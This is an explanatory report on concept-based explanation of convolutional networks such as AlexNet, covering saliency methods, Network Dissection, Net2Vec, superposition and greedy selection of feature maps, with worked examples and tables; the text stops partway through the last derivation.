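# Explaining convolutional networks by linking concepts to late feature maps

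## Background on feature maps, masks and saliency maps

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through layers of learned filters. Its behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, and reading them one by one reveals almost nothing about why the network classified a given photograph as "bedroom". Concept-based explanation tries to explain the network by relating things that people can name in an image, such as a bed or a beak, to activity inside the network, usually in its last convolutional layers. These concepts need not be among the classes the network was trained to label. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that has no output for heads or legs, although a safety auditor may want to know whether the network encodes them.

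### From photograph to class scores

The input in this example is a photograph of a bedroom, 224 pixels on each side, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The network is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and the original version sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained the same architecture on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Their version identified the correct kind of scene for half of the test images.

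A filter is a small block of weights. In AlexNet's first layer each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in all three colours. The network lays the filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant, the bias. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero, a step that goes by the name of ReLU (rectified linear unit). Then the filter moves four pixels along and the sum starts again. In symbols, filter $k$ produces at position $(i,j)$ the activation

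$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b^k + \sum_{c,u,v} w^k_{cuv}\, x_{c,\,si+u,\,sj+v}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $c$ runs over its channels, $u$ and $v$ run over the positions inside the filter, and $s$ is the step, or stride. The whole grid of these activations is the filter's feature map. Later layers do the same thing with the feature maps of the layer before in place of the colours.

AlexNet also applies max pooling after its first, second and fifth convolutional layers. It moves a 3 × 3 window across each feature map, two positions at a time, and keeps only the largest value in each window. This reduces the map's height and width by about half, and the result stays the same when a pattern shifts slightly within a window.

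Most of what follows concerns the fifth and last convolutional layer. Its 256 filters produce 256 feature maps, each a grid of 13 × 13 activations. A final pooling step reduces each grid to 6 × 6. The fully connected layers then combine the resulting 9,216 numbers into one class score $y_c$ for each kind of scene, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{y_c} / \sum_{d} e^{y_d}$. The network's decision is the class with the highest score, such as "bedroom".

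### Why late layers carry more meaning and less detail

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the patch of the photograph that can affect its value. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from the architecture alone:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and the product is over the strides of all the layers before it. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the receptive field is 10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 + 1 = 163 pixels wide. Each position in that layer can therefore depend on pixels across most of the photograph's width.

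In practice, a filter's activation depends on a much smaller region of the image than it could in theory. Zhou and colleagues measured this by placing a small patch of random pixels at about 5,000 positions on each image and recording how much each placement changed the activation. The table compares their averages for the scene-trained network with the theoretical widths.

| Layer | Feature maps | Grid | Receptive field in theory (pixels) | As measured (pixels) |
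|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 | – |
| First pooling | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 18 |
| Second pooling | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37 |
| Third convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52 |
| Fourth convolution | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60 |
| Fifth convolution | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 | – |
| Final pooling | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72 |

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports the same pattern in general terms, with influence following a bell curve and taking up only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

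The table also shows why detail is lost. Neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, because the strides before it multiply to 4 × 2 × 2. A bedside lamp 30 pixels wide spans only about two positions, so a feature map in this layer is too coarse to show the lamp's outline.

Later filters can respond to more meaningful patterns because they build on the outputs of earlier ones. A first-layer filter covers only an 11 × 11 patch of raw colour, enough to detect an edge or a blotch. A fifth-layer filter combines the outputs of many fourth-layer filters, which themselves combine earlier ones, over a much larger area. To test whether people could name what the filters detect, Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 image regions with the strongest response for each filter and asked what the regions had in common. For early layers, the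 workers mostly named colours and simple elements such as lines. For late layers, they more often named objects and scenes. The comparison includes only filters whose label fitted more than 75% of the regions, about 60% of the filters in each layer, so many filters have no clear name.

The names given to filters depend on the training images. *Places* (2016) compares two copies of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and the other on the object photographs of ImageNet. After the final pooling step, the scene-trained copy had more filters for beds, chairs and buildings, while the object-trained copy had more for dogs and people's heads.

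### Concepts, annotation masks and masking

In this report, a concept is an aspect of an image that a person can name. It may be a whole object (bed), a part (headboard), a material (wood) or a texture (striped). Researchers need labelled examples to study a concept. Some methods require only a label for the whole image, which records that it contains a bed. Others also require the bed's location, which is given by an annotation mask, a grid the size of the photograph that marks whether each pixel belongs to the concept. A person usually draws the mask by hand, and this doesn't alter the photograph or the network.

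Masking means removing something to see what changes, and is different from a mask despite the similar name. A researcher can mask pixels by covering part of the photograph with grey or noise, as Zhou and colleagues did with their small patches. A researcher can also leave the photograph unchanged and mask a channel by setting all 169 activations of one feature map to zero before they reach the later layers.

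Painting over part of an image and zeroing a feature map remove different things. Painting over a bed also removes the pillow on it and adds a grey shape. Zeroing a feature map removes that filter's response everywhere in the image, including its response to things other than beds. The terms "mask" and "masking" are easy to confuse because researchers often use an annotation mask to guide the masking, painting over exactly the pixels labelled as bed.

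Annotation masks have another use, which is to measure how well two regions agree. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(M, D) = \frac{|M \cap D|}{|M \cup D|}$$

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a bed takes up 40 of them. A feature map responds to a region of 50 pixels, 30 of which lie on the bed. Together the two regions cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 30/60, or 0.5. If the feature map responded to the entire image, it would cover every bed pixel, but the IoU would fall to 40/100, or 0.4. The measure therefore penalises covering pixels outside the bed as well as missing pixels on it. *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Xie, Sarker and colleagues, 2017) used IoU to score how well a set of feature maps covers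 a concept's pixels in a photograph of a scene.

### Three ways to compute pixel-level saliency

IoU compares a response with a label and doesn't use the class score. Pixel-level saliency assigns each pixel or small region of the photograph a number for its importance to the "bedroom" score, without using concept labels. Researchers usually display these numbers as a heat map over the image.

The simplest method is the **input gradient**. It asks how much the class score $y_c$ would change if one pixel value $x_i$ changed very slightly:

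$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The procedure that computes gradients during training also computes these values, in one backward pass. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bedroom, where high values on the bed's pixels suggest that the decision is highly sensitive to the presence of the bed.

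A gradient can only suggest which inputs matter, because it measures sensitivity to a tiny change in an input, which can differ from the effect of removing that input. Consider an output $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ with $x = 2$. Then $y$ equals 1, and changing $x$ slightly has no effect, so the gradient is zero. But setting $x$ to zero lowers $y$ to zero, so the gradient fails to show that the whole output depended on $x$.

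**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju and colleagues, works on feature maps instead of pixels, typically those of the last convolutional layer. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, sets it out as a short recipe. First compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in the layer. Then average these gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per map:

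$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in the map, 169 in AlexNet's case. Finally add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

At a position where one map has activation 4 and weight 0.5, and another has activation 6 and weight −0.1, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. For AlexNet, Grad-CAM sums over 256 maps to get a 13 × 13 grid. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, which produces the smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM picture. The last step discards negative totals, so regions that count against "bedroom" do not show up.

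**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)**, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the class score as a quantity to share out. All of it starts at the output, and each layer passes its share down to the layer below in proportion to what each input supplied. If $a_j$ is the activation of a lower unit and $w_{jk}$ the weight that connects it to an upper unit with relevance $R_k$, the basic rule is

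$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

If an upper unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs supplied 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevance 4 and 2, respectively. The rule preserves the total as it is repeated down to the pixels, so the pixel values add up to the original score, apart from what the bias terms absorb. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator, which could otherwise come close to zero. Unlike the absolute gradient, LRP can give a pixel a negative value, which marks it as evidence against the class.

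Birchfield tested whether two such maps, the input gradient and Grad-CAM, track what a network relies on, using a small network with a planted shortcut. Every training image of an automobile had a white 5 × 5 square in the top-left corner, and no image of a cat had one. The trained network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% without it, so it relied on the square. When the square was present, the brightest point of the map fell inside it for 96% of images with the gradient and for all images with Grad-CAM.

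On images without the square, though, the brightest point still fell in that empty corner for 56% and 92% of images. This is a toy experiment with two classes, from a textbook that Birchfield produced largely with an AI model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It is still a clear example of a heat map that peaks where the thing in question is missing.

### Presence and contribution

Even an accurate saliency map doesn't show which concept the network used. If the map highlights a bed, the score may depend on the bed as a whole, the weave of the blanket, or the long horizontal edge of the mattress. Schwalbe objects that heat maps concern single images and give no insight into how the network encodes things internally. Xie and colleagues similarly object that pixel-level methods leave it unclear whether the groups of pixels that make up a concept affect the decision.

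A network represents a concept such as "bed" if its activations differ systematically when a bed is in the image. This is called concept presence, and a high IoU between a feature map's response and the annotation mask for "bed" is evidence of it. Concept contribution means that the representation also affects the decision, so the output would change without it. The direct way to test this is to remove the representation.

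A network can represent a concept without using it to classify an image, as in a small made-up network with two feature maps and two classes, bedroom and corridor. One map responds to beds. The other responds to ceilings, and its active region matches the annotated ceiling with an IoU of 0.9, so by any reasonable standard the network represents ceilings. For our photograph, the average activation is 3 in the bed map and 2 in the ceiling map. The bedroom score gives the bed average a weight of 1 and the ceiling average a weight of 0, while the corridor score gives both a weight of 0. The scores are therefore 3 and 0, which softmax turns into a 95% probability for bedroom. Setting the ceiling map to zero leaves this probability at 95%, but setting the bed map to zero lowers it to 50%.

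The ceiling map can leave the probability unchanged even when its weights are not 0. If both classes give it a weight of 0.5, the scores become 4 and 1. Softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so the probability is still 95%. But the bedroom score now rises with the ceiling's activation, so a Grad-CAM map for "bedroom" would highlight the ceiling. Whether a concept contributes can therefore depend on whether one measures a single class score or the choice between classes.

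## Whether a concept sits in one feature map or many

A scene classifier could represent beds in one feature map that is active on beds and almost nowhere else. It could also use several maps, none of which responds to beds alone, which researchers call a distributed representation. The difference matters when someone wants to remove a concept from a network. Zeroing a map removes "bed" if the concept has that map to itself, but if the concept is spread over several maps, zeroing one leaves most of the signal in place and may damage other concepts too.

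### One filter, one label

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues made the best case that a concept sits in one feature map. They treated every filter as if it served only to outline one concept, and measured how well it did so.

Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) merges five existing datasets to provide annotation masks for many concepts. It has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image. The number of examples per concept varies widely, averaging 1,703 for materials but only 38 for scenes.

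To score filter $k$, they ran all the images through the network and recorded the filter's activation at every position. They then set a threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Next they stretched each feature map to the size of the annotation masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring positions. The pixels that reach the threshold form the filter's region $M_k(x)$ in image $x$. The last step compares this region with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$, summed over the dataset:

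$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the filter counts as a detector for the concept. A filter can exceed this threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring one. The method therefore gives each filter at most one label by design, so this can't count as a finding.

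An IoU of 0.04 is a low cut-off, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. But the activation threshold makes high scores impossible for large concepts. In a 13 × 13 feature map, it leaves less than one active position per image on average. If a concept fills 5% of all pixels and the filter's region covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when the whole region lies on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other IoU cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

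*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the extended version of the study, gives an idea of how many filters deserve their label. It used the scene-trained AlexNet and descriptions people wrote for its filters in 2014. Raters accepted a human description for 194 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer. Of these, 114 were for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials.

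The raters also judged the automatic labels of these 194 filters, and found that 71% described most of the filter's top image regions, against 91% of the human descriptions. So about 138 filters, slightly more than half of the layer, had both a recognisable pattern and an automatic label that matched it. In the first layer, only 37% of the automatic labels matched. Some labels failed because a filter can't score well for a concept that is missing from Broden.

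### Rotating the feature maps

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of filters looked as meaningful to people as single filters did. If that were right, even a good label for filter 13 would be no more informative than a label for a random mixture.

Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where each position has a vector of 256 activations. They multiplied the vector by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which replaces the 256 maps with 256 mixtures of them. This loses no information, because multiplying by $Q^T$ restores the original. When they dissected the mixtures in the same way, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

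Training aligns concepts with single filters far more often than chance would, but the network can work without this alignment. In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's fully connected layers on the rotated maps and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% on the original maps. Batch normalization, a common training step that rescales the activations in each layer, also sharply reduced the number of detectors, but accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50.0% without it.

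The rotation test compares single filters with random mixtures of filters. A supporter of distributed representations would instead compare the best filter for "bed" with the best mixture for "bed".

### More concepts than channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared single feature maps with combinations of them as encodings of a concept. They made the comparison because a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts the network may need. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, has 256 filters, so it can't give each of Broden's 1,197 concepts its own. If it encodes all of them, it has to use combinations of filters.

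*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a small example of concepts spread across neurons, with three colours and two neurons. Red has the activation pattern $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, which are three vectors at equal angles. (ReLU would remove the negative values, but the idea is the same.) Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of red's pattern and adding the products gives 1 for red and −1/2 for green or blue. The other two colours can be read off in the same way, although neither neuron stands for a single colour.

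In this arrangement, concepts that occur together interfere with each other. If red and green occur together, their patterns add up to $(1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$, and the reading for red falls from 1 to 1/2. If all three colours occur together, their patterns cancel to $(0, 0)$, as if no colour were there. Such an arrangement, with more concepts than neurons, is called superposition, and it works best when few of the concepts are present at once.

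The counting argument has a gap, however, because the 1,197 concepts are the ones people chose to label, and a scene classifier may not need to encode them all. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 filters. Many more distinct detectors emerged, as one would expect if filters had been in short supply. But with 1,024 or 2,048 filters, the number of distinct detectors did not rise significantly further. They suggest that either this architecture can't separate more concepts or more of them wouldn't help to classify scenes.

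A filter can respond to more than one concept even if the layer has enough filters to give each concept its own. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that the directions that encode concepts may be rotated relative to the individual neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds two other possible causes, noise and sparse regularization, which is a training penalty that favours few active neurons.

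### Weighted sums of feature maps

Fong and Vedaldi's main evidence doesn't depend on counting. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and, for each Broden concept, learned one weight per filter. The predicted mask for the concept is

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 where feature map $k$ exceeds its top-0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the weighted total to a value between 0 and 1. A position belongs to the predicted region if this value is above 1/2, that is, if the weighted total is positive.

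Suppose the weights for "bed" are 1.5 for a map that responds to headboards, 1 for a pillow map and −2 for a sofa map. Where the headboard and pillow maps are both active, the total is 2.5 and $\sigma$ gives 0.92, so the position counts as bed. Where the pillow and sofa maps are active, the total is −1 and $\sigma$ gives 0.27, so a cushion on a sofa doesn't count. The pillow map alone couldn't distinguish the bed from the sofa, because it is active in both cases.

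This is the segmentation task, for which 682 concepts had pixel-level masks. In a second task, classification, the weighted sum was used only to predict whether the concept was somewhere in the image. For this task, Fong and Vedaldi averaged each feature map's activations over all positions, without a threshold, and added a bias term. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter on held-out images.

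| Convolutional layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| Second | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Third | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Fourth | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| Fifth | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These percentages measure how often the combination did better, but not by how much. On average, it improved the scores two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks such as tracking objects in video.

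The wins are not very surprising, because a single filter is a weighted sum with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. With ideal training, the learned weights could never do worse on the training images. In fifth-layer segmentation, however, they lost to the single filter on about a quarter of all concepts. Fong and Vedaldi traced such losses to two causes. Some concepts were rare, mostly with 10 to 100 training images, so the weights overfitted. Others were objects that cover less than 1% of the image, which is under two positions in a 13 × 13 grid. In classification, 103 of the 133 losing concepts had at most 20 positive training images. The losses on these concepts mostly reflect a lack of data, and give little reason to think that each concept sits in a single filter.

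Fong and Vedaldi also found that the single-filter method looks better on average than it does on individual images. For many images that contain a dog, the best "dog" filter had an IoU of zero, often because no activation passed the threshold. Neither an IoU summed over the dataset nor a display of the images with the strongest response shows these zeros. They instead picked images from every tenth of the range of non-zero scores. For "dog" and "airplane", the weighted sum gave informative masks for most of these images, even near the bottom of the range, while the single filter's masks made sense only nearer the top.

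### How many filters a concept needs

Fong and Vedaldi tested how many filters a concept needs by keeping only the filters with the largest absolute weights and relearning their weights. In the fifth layer, segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification mostly needed more filters. Its performance levelled off by 50 filters for most kinds of concept, though for scenes it came close to its best at about 15.

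These numbers depend partly on the fitting method and the sizes tested, so they don't show how many filters hold a concept. Segmentation scores for parts and materials fell when more filters were available, although an extra filter can't remove information from the others. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to less stable training, so the peak at 8 partly reflects how they fitted the weights. They also tried only certain sizes, such as 8, 16 and 32, so the true peak could lie between them. A different selection rule, such as the greedy selection discussed in the next section, could also change the numbers.

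The single-filter and weighted-sum views largely agree on which filters matter. For 82.5% of the segmentation concepts in the fifth layer, a filter's own IoU correlated significantly with its learned weight, with negative weights counted as zero. The test is lenient, since with 256 filters a correlation of only 0.16 is significant at p < 0.01. For "dog" and "airplane", the two concepts plotted, the relation was strong. A filter that Network Dissection labels "dog" is therefore probably one of the larger contributors to the combination for "dog", even if it doesn't encode dogs alone.

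### Shared filters and shared concepts

Fong and Vedaldi claimed that a concept usually needs several maps and that a map often helps encode several concepts. These claims need separate evidence because the first can hold without the second. For example, a headboard map and a pillow map might together encode "bed" without either helping to encode any other concept.

The second claim is less likely to hold if the first does not. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, give the example of a bird classifier with one filter that responds to both blue heads and black heads, and another that responds only to blue heads. If both filters are active, the head is probably blue, and if only the first is active, it is probably black. When a network has to distinguish two concepts that activate the same map, it must use other maps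 as well.

Fong and Vedaldi measured sharing by counting how many concepts each filter was the best single filter for. In segmentation, about 15% of first-layer filters were best for at least 20 concepts, as were several filters in later layers. Some sharing was inevitable in this count, because with 682 concepts and 256 filters, the fifth layer must average 2.7 concepts per filter.

Concepts that share a filter may have something in common. Filter 66 in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. These could count as three concepts or as one, the body of a grazing animal, for which Broden has no label. Zhou and colleagues found a harder case in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, where a single filter responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, though even these may share a shape and a colour.

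### What a better readout proves

A weighted sum of a layer's feature maps that outlines beds better than any single filter shows that the layer contains more information about beds than any one map, but not that the network itself combines the maps this way. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights outside the network, to annotation masks that the network never received. They also applied the weights to thresholded maps, whereas AlexNet's next layer uses the full activations after pooling.

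Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that probing, which trains a separate classifier on a network's activations, may pick up a mere correlation between the activations and the concept. For example, a layer might represent beds, tables and cupboards but not wood as such. A weighted sum of the three furniture maps would still outline much of the wood in a bedroom, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network has a distributed representation of wood.

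A high IoU for a single filter has the same weakness, as with the ceiling map in the previous section's made-up network. Network Dissection's and Net2Vec's scores are therefore evidence that a concept is present. Testing whether it contributes to the network's output requires an intervention such as unit ablation, which zeroes single filters.

### Taking a channel apart

Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a filter's activations, so it can't reveal a second meaning that occurs at weaker ones. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) divides each neuron's activations into ranges and labels each range separately. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and an amusement park in different ranges. On manual inspection, only 15% of the neurons had the same meaning in every range.

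That seems to conflict with the AlexNet result, in which raters found 194 of 256 filters interpretable. The two results come from different networks and different tests. The raters saw only the image regions that produced the strongest responses, so they could judge a filter interpretable even if its weaker responses had quite different meanings. The 15% also depends on someone's judgement of when two labels mean the same thing.

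More recent methods try to separate the meanings of such a channel. Hesse and colleagues published one for convolutional networks in 2025. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), it uses the earlier activity that feeds into the channel. If one pattern of earlier activity drives the channel for windmills and another for closets, the method splits the channel in two and connects each half to one pattern, without retraining the network. A related method, PURE, finds the same kind of separate pathways but leaves the network unchanged and treats the parts as virtual neurons.

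Overlap with annotation masks doesn't show whether a filter like number 66, which responds to sheep, horses and cows, detects one concept or three. If the same earlier activity drives the filter for all three animals, it probably detects one concept that had no label. If its responses to the three animals depend on different pathways, it has three meanings in a stronger sense, because the network computes them separately before merging them.

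*DUNE* (2026) separates a unit's concepts by first collecting the positions across a dataset where the unit is most active. If the unit has several meanings, these positions should include several concepts. The number of positions matters because a larger number includes weaker activations and may capture concepts that the single top-0.5% threshold misses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't repair individual channels. It looks for a new set of directions in which to describe the whole layer. It is a small extra network that turns the layer's $n$ activations into $m$ new numbers, with $m$ much larger than $n$, and then reconstructs the original activations from them. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the training objective:

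$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\|x - f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f_{\text{enc}}(x)\|_1\Big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the new numbers, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, $x$ could be the 256 activations at one position.

The example with three colours shows why the penalty is necessary. Red and green together gave the activations $(1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$. An autoencoder with one new number per colour can reconstruct these as 1 red, 1 green and 0 blue. But because the three patterns cancel, 2 red, 2 green and 1 blue gives the same activations. If the new numbers can't be negative, the penalty is smaller for the first answer, which is correct and has a total of 2 instead of 5. The method therefore relies on few concepts being present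 at a time.

In Net2Vec, a researcher starts with a labelled concept and learns the weights for it. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so a person has to work out afterwards what each new number responds to. This avoids the limits of Broden's vocabulary, but some of the new numbers may correspond to nothing real. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes a statistical procedure to limit such false discoveries. Its examples of successful features are words and grammatical structures, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites work on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. These results can't show that the method would separate beds from lamps in a scene classifier. Since the training objective doesn't include the class score, finding a feature is again evidence only that a concept is present, not that it affects the score.

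### Labels from concept induction

In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues label neurons by logical reasoning and need no annotation masks. They trained a ResNet50V2 network to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied a dense layer of 64 neurons near its output. Unlike a feature map, each of these neurons gives one number for the whole image, so there is no region to compare with a mask.

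For each neuron, the positive images are those that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative images are those that reach at most 20%. Each image comes with a list of the objects in it. In concept induction, a program searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for a description that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. The program ranks descriptions by coverage, the share of all the example images that a description sorts correctly. For neuron 1, the best description was "cross_walk".

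Dalal and colleagues then checked each label on new images from a Google search. Neuron 1 activated for 88.7% of the "cross_walk" images and 28.9% of the images for other labels. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron. Fourteen neurons never activated, and 20 of the other 50 had a confirmed label. On more held-out images, 19 of these 20 responded significantly more strongly to their concept than to others.

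The check on new images was essential because coverage can be high even for a poor label. Negative images outnumber positive ones, so a description that fits almost no images still correctly classifies nearly all of them. For example, neuron 60 received the label "paper_towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, yet none of the 87 new images for that label activated it.

Confirming a label also has a weakness, because it ignores how often the neuron responds to other things. Neuron 43 was confirmed as a detector for the central reservation of a road, with 95.5% of matching images activating it, but 85.0% of other images activated it too. A neuron can also have more than one confirmed label. Neuron 49 was confirmed as "footboard, chain", and also as "Bedroom" when the language model GPT-4 proposed the labels.

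Groups of neurons did better than single neurons. Four neurons responded to skyscrapers, and the table gives the share of images that activated every neuron in a group.

| Neurons | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Requiring all four neurons to activate reduces false alarms by about three quarters but misses almost a fifth of the skyscrapers. The whole layer holds even more information. Dalal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on all 64 neurons, and the one for paper towels was right on 91.7% of test images, although the neuron labelled "paper_towels, jar" had failed completely. This supports the view that concepts are spread over several neurons, but Lee and colleagues caution that the network itself may not use the information such a classifier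 picks up.

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) argues that earlier labels, even those that pass testing, name the objects a neuron responds to but not the visual properties that activate it. It therefore applies concept induction to measured properties of image patches at three depths of the network.

An experiment in the extended Network Dissection study partly supports the objection. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on scenes. One filter changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and in between, its top label was "white" and then "crystalline". Of the 117 filters that changed their concept, 47 moved to one with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour, while only 13 moved to a similar kind of object. A filter labelled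 "dog" may therefore respond in large part to fur or to the colour white.

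## Finding the feature maps that cover a concept

Xie and colleagues also looked for concepts in combinations of feature maps. For each concept in each photograph, they searched for a small set of whole maps that together cover the concept's pixels, whereas Net2Vec learns a weight for each map. Their recognition score is the IoU between the area the selected maps cover and the annotation mask.

They had seen that a single map can behave inconsistently. They took one map from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on objects and traced its activations back to the pixels of several photographs. In one picture of a cat, the pixels seemed to correspond to the cat's face or fur. In another, they included no part of the cat, and in a third it was unclear whether they matched any concept.

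### Tracing a map back to pixels

A 13 × 13 feature map is too coarse to outline most objects, so Xie and colleagues traced its activations back to pixels by deconvolution, a method that Zeiler and Fergus applied to image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It keeps the activations of interest, sets all others in the layer to zero, and sends what remains backwards through the network. On the way down it repeats three operations:

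- **Unpooling** reverses max pooling. During the forward pass, the software records which position in each pooling window held the largest value. These records are the pooling switches. If the largest value was in the top-right corner of a 3 × 3 window, the backward value goes to that corner and the other eight positions get zero.
- **Rectification** sets negative values to zero.
- **Filtering** uses the layer's own filters in reverse. Each position adds a copy of the filter, scaled by the value there, to the patch that the filter covers.

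This produces a grid of values the size of the photograph. Xie and colleagues computed one such grid for each feature map and added up the grids of the selected maps. They then compared the region formed by the pixels that represent activations with the annotation mask.

The paper does not state how large a summed value must be for its pixel to count, although this could change the scores considerably. The receptive field of a single position in the last convolutional layer can cover about 53% of the photograph, so a rule that counted every non-zero value could mark much of the photograph based on a few activations.

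### Adding one map at a time

With 256 maps there are $2^{256}$ possible sets, far too many to try. Xie and colleagues used a greedy algorithm that starts with an empty set and a score of zero. At each step it computes the score from adding each remaining map, then permanently adds the map that gives the highest score. It stops when the best addition raises the score by 0.01 or less.

Suppose a concept takes up pixels 1 to 6. Map A covers pixels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, map B covers 1, 2 and 3, and map C covers 4, 5 and 6. The table shows each candidate's score.

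| Maps already chosen | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/7 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| A | – | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| A and B | – | – | 6/7 |

The algorithm takes A first because A alone covers more of the concept than B or C does. B and C then tie, so it takes whichever comes first in the list and adds the other in the last step. It ends with all three maps and a score of 6/7, or about 0.86. B and C without A would have scored 1, but the algorithm can't drop A, so pixel 7 stays in the region.

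The example assumes that a pixel is covered if any chosen map covers it. This holds if the maps' values don't cancel when added. In a real deconvolution they could cancel, because the last filtering step can produce negative values.

Xie and colleagues wanted a small set of maps that respond to different parts of the concept, and the greedy rule favours such sets. Once A is in the set, a map that covers only pixels 2 to 5 adds nothing. But the rule is lenient about pixels outside the concept. If the current intersection is $I$ and the union $U$, a new map that adds $t$ pixels on the concept and $f$ pixels off it changes the score from $I/U$ to $(I+t)/(U+f)$. This is an improvement whenever

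$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{I}{U}$$

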